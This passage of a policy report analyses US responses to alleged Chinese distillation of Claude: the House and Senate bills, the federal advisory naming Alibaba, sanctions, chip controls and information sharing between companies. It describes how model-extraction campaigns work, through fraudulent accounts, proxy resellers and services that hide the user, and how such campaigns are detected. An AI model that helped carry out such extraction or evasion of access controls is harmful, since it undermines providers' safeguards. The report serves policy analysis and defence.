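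But the letter gave officials a reason to keep the restrictions. If operators could open almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, Anthropic could hardly promise that no Chinese military user would get in. Anthropic could reply that the operators in the Alibaba case used its less capable Opus models, and that it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos. Its answer is weaker for Fable. On 22 July, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that a top White House official had accused Moonshot of secretly copying Fable to build its new model, Kimi K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI made the same accusation in September.

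### How the two bills would work

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. In June, Huizenga offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress often uses to pass other measures.

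Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, were preparing their own amendment to the defence bill when Anthropic's letter became public. By August, they had a stand-alone bill, the U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026). Its other sponsors include Tim Scott, to whom Anthropic had addressed the letter.

The bills define a "model extraction attack" in almost the same way, as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The attacker must also have evaded access controls, used false credentials or broken the owner's terms against training on its model's answers. The bills set no minimum number of exchanges.

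This goes well beyond what Anthropic calls illicit distillation. A student in Shanghai who openly trained a small chatbot on a few hundred of Claude's answers could technically qualify as an attacker. AI companies would also gain some influence over whom the government can punish, because they write the terms.

The Commerce Department could infer the purpose of the extraction from circumstantial evidence, such as the volume of requests, their focus on particular abilities, the coordinated use of many accounts, and the timing of another model's development. Anthropic has already published most of this evidence about Alibaba. Officials would not have to prove that Claude's answers improved Qwen, but they would have to decide who was behind the accounts, and the bills set no standard of proof for that.

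Commerce would have 180 days to identify the labs and the people who supply them with accounts. It could then use the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies that need a licence to receive controlled American technology. The President could also impose blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it. The main differences are in who decides:

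| | Huizenga's text, June 2026 | Hagerty and Kim's BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | a committee of government agencies votes on each company | Commerce must add every attacker it identifies |
| Blocking sanctions | the President may impose them | the President must impose them or issue a waiver |
| Attackers identified in the first assessment | sanctions possible, but no required vote on the Entity List | both penalties apply |

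Just Security defends the House approach because a threat that the President can postpone or withdraw gives a lab a reason to stop. But a President might never use the power, or might give it up in return for something else from Beijing. Under the Senate bill, the President could waive the penalties only by certifying to Congress that this was in the national interest and explaining why. That would make inaction harder, but it would also make a mistake more harmful, since a company that Commerce wrongly identified would face the full penalties unless the President stepped in.

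Oddly, Huizenga's text requires a vote on the Entity List only for attackers that Commerce identifies after it finishes its first assessment. The vote must take place within 210 days of the bill becoming law, so if the assessment took the full 180 days, only 30 would remain.

Both bills would create a public list of those who had carried out attacks "in the past year". If the President signed one of them on 31 December 2026 and Commerce finished its assessment on 29 June 2027, the list would cover only attacks since late June 2026. It would exclude the exchanges in Anthropic's letter but could include the July exchanges in its September report. Commerce also could not publish an AI company's confidential information on the list without permission, so the list might name Alibaba as an attacker without showing the evidence.

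*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported in mid-October that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. A month later, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to adopt Huizenga's bill in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. In early December, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed no final text agreed with the Senate. Until the two chambers agree on a text, they could include either plan or leave both out.

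Members of both parties proposed a milder bill in October. It would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to write guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The guidance could help companies defend themselves, but it would not penalise anyone.

### September to November: Alibaba by name

The NSA, CISA and FBI named Alibaba in their advisory of 8 September. An advisory has no legal force, and this one consisted of accusations and advice to companies.

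The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is much weaker than accusing the government of directing them, because officials can know that labs are copying American models without ordering it, paying for it or approving of it. Shops on Taobao openly sold access to Claude, so it would be surprising if nobody in the Chinese government knew about the market. The attribution section of the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory repeats the judgement without giving evidence for it. Both bills would have Commerce investigate the more specific question of whether any Chinese government agency gave the labs material assistance.

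The advisory did not lead to quick penalties. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation. This was the government's choice, because Commerce can already add companies to the list without a new law.

On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Remote access lets a company train models on chips it could not import, by renting time on them in another country. IAPS had recommended in the spring that the government address remote access, partly because it could help labs use distilled data.

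Four days later, two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had opened the investigation in April, when the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) named Alibaba as one of the developers that concerned them. In the report's foreword, they wrote that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap" (House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China, 2026). This went considerably further than the agencies, which had accused companies of the copying and said only that the Chinese government probably knew.

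The chairmen offered little new public evidence for the report's finding on distillation. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the finding cites the September advisory. The chairmen also received classified briefings, so they may know more than they published.

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. According to Bot Mutiny, Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer or maintained a commercial agreement with one. If Claude's answers improved these models, an American company may be benefiting from copying it had no part in.

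The chairmen made 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that one was to bar Chinese models from federal contract work. The chairmen also called for penalties on labs that extract capabilities illicitly. Most of the recommendations would take effect only if Congress made them law.

In late November, the US Commerce Department put Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, for reasons unrelated to Claude. The department saw a significant risk that Apex and six other companies would help divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, connected the decision to Apex's links with Megaspeed, which was also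 put on the list. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", denied diverting any chips and promised to "seek all legal avenues" to defend itself, according to Liang (2026), in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*.

### China's replies

China's commerce ministry has denied the copying, and its foreign ministry dismissed the September advisory as smears. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the April memo as the start of a new round of technology controls, and attributes it to American unease about China's progress in AI, especially in open-source models.

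Later events give this argument some support. Between June and November, the United States took action against Alibaba over military ties and chips, and tightened Chinese companies' access to computing power. People in Beijing could understandably see the distillation charge as one more justification for a policy Washington already had. But the American government can want to slow China down and still be right about the fake accounts. China's authorities are in a good position to check the accusation, because transfer stations take payment through WeChat and Alipay.

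No Chinese countermeasure expressly tied to the distillation dispute is publicly known. The House chairmen wrote that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, but they presented this as a risk of depending on Chinese technology. Alibaba made its own decision to ban Claude Code after the discovery of the hidden marker.

### Would sanctions reach the resellers?

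Zhipu's experience suggests that the Entity List alone would not stop copying. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to it in 17 days. The list restricts what American companies can export to Zhipu, but a question sent to Claude is not normally an export, and a reseller can send it anyway. But Commerce had listed Zhipu for other reasons, so the case doesn't show how a lab would react if it expected to be listed for distillation.

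Both bills cover resellers as well as labs. Commerce would look for foreigners who knowingly supply accounts to get around an AI company's location restrictions. But it would mainly consider suppliers based in China or Russia, or controlled by someone there, so an independent proxy business in Thailand might not be covered. An American one would fall outside the definition, though prosecutors could pursue it under other laws.

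Sanctions could seriously hurt a large reseller that depends on American cloud servers or payment companies, but they would do little to someone who sells accounts on Taobao under a false name, owns nothing in the United States and can open another shop the next day.

The threat of sanctions might work better on the resellers' biggest customers. Suppose that copying is worth $200 million to a lab because it can release a better model sooner, and that sanctions would cost it $1 billion. Both figures are invented for illustration. The lab loses on average if the chance of punishment is higher than

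$$\frac{\$200 \text{ million}}{\$1{,}000 \text{ million}} = 20\%$$

A company as large as Alibaba, with extensive business abroad, would have much more than $1 billion to lose, so even a small chance of punishment could deter it. A lab with few foreign customers would have less reason to worry. The threat also depends on whether the government can identify the customer behind a proxy. If labs expected the government to guess, they would have less reason to stop, because they could be punished anyway.

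Strong sanctions would also affect other companies. Just Security warns that American cloud providers would have to screen customers for links to sanctioned labs, and that companies with products built on Chinese open-weight models would face difficult legal questions. Airbnb, for example, might be able to keep using a copy of Qwen it had already downloaded, but it would need to know whether the licence counted as a dealing with Alibaba. The government could reduce the disruption by giving such companies time to switch or general permission to continue.

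Some American expertise would still reach Chinese labs legally. The House chairmen cited a Forbes report that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year selling training data to those labs.

### Would chip controls?

Chip controls do nothing to stop a reseller from sending questions to Claude. They are supposed to limit what a lab can do with the answers, but fine-tuning needs surprisingly little computing power. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For a model that uses 30 billion parameters at a time, and 100 billion tokens of Claude's text, that comes to

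$$6 \times (30 \times 10^9) \times (100 \times 10^9) = 1.8 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations}$$

An Nvidia H100, an advanced AI chip, can sustain roughly 400 trillion operations a second in training. With 1,000 of them, the job would take

$$\frac{1.8 \times 10^{22}}{1{,}000 \times (4 \times 10^{14})} = 45{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or about half a day. A larger model or several passes through the data would take longer, but any major lab could manage it. A chip shortage has much more effect on a model's initial training and on reinforcement learning, and on how many customers the lab can serve afterwards.

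A chip shortage also makes copying more attractive, because Claude runs on someone else's chips. This is a good argument for combining chip controls with measures against distillation, as IAPS recommends. It also means the rule of 16 November could increase demand for the resellers' services.

### Would sharing information?

Sharing information is the most direct way to reach the resellers, since they often use the same suppliers for several companies' models. If Anthropic finds one payment card behind 40 fraudulent accounts, OpenAI can check whether any of its own accounts use that card. They can do this without establishing which Chinese lab was the final customer.

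AI companies have been cautious about sharing evidence of distillation with each other because of antitrust law. An article in Just Security says courts would probably allow competitors to share narrow technical evidence, but companies' lawyers have to examine each case and will tend to say no. The government addressed a similar concern in 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing legitimate information about cyberattacks. Congress wrote that protection into law a year later. The Law Reform Institute, to which the article's author belongs, asked both agencies for a similar statement on distillation. Anthropic was still asking for clearer guidance in June.

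The bills would let companies report attacks confidentially to the Commerce Department, but they would not solve the problem because they would not protect companies that share information with each other. Reports that go through the department could also arrive too late, since resellers can set up a new proxy within hours.

According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese labs also reach American models through cloud providers and through services that combine many companies' models and automatically hide who the user is. When one route closes, the labs' software switches to another. The agencies therefore want cloud providers and these services to join the AI labs in sharing what they see.

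Sharing evidence also makes errors more harmful. If one lab wrongly flags a customer, that customer could lose access to every leading model at once. Companies could avoid most of this harm by sharing evidence, such as reused cards and server addresses, only from networks they have already investigated, and by letting customers appeal.
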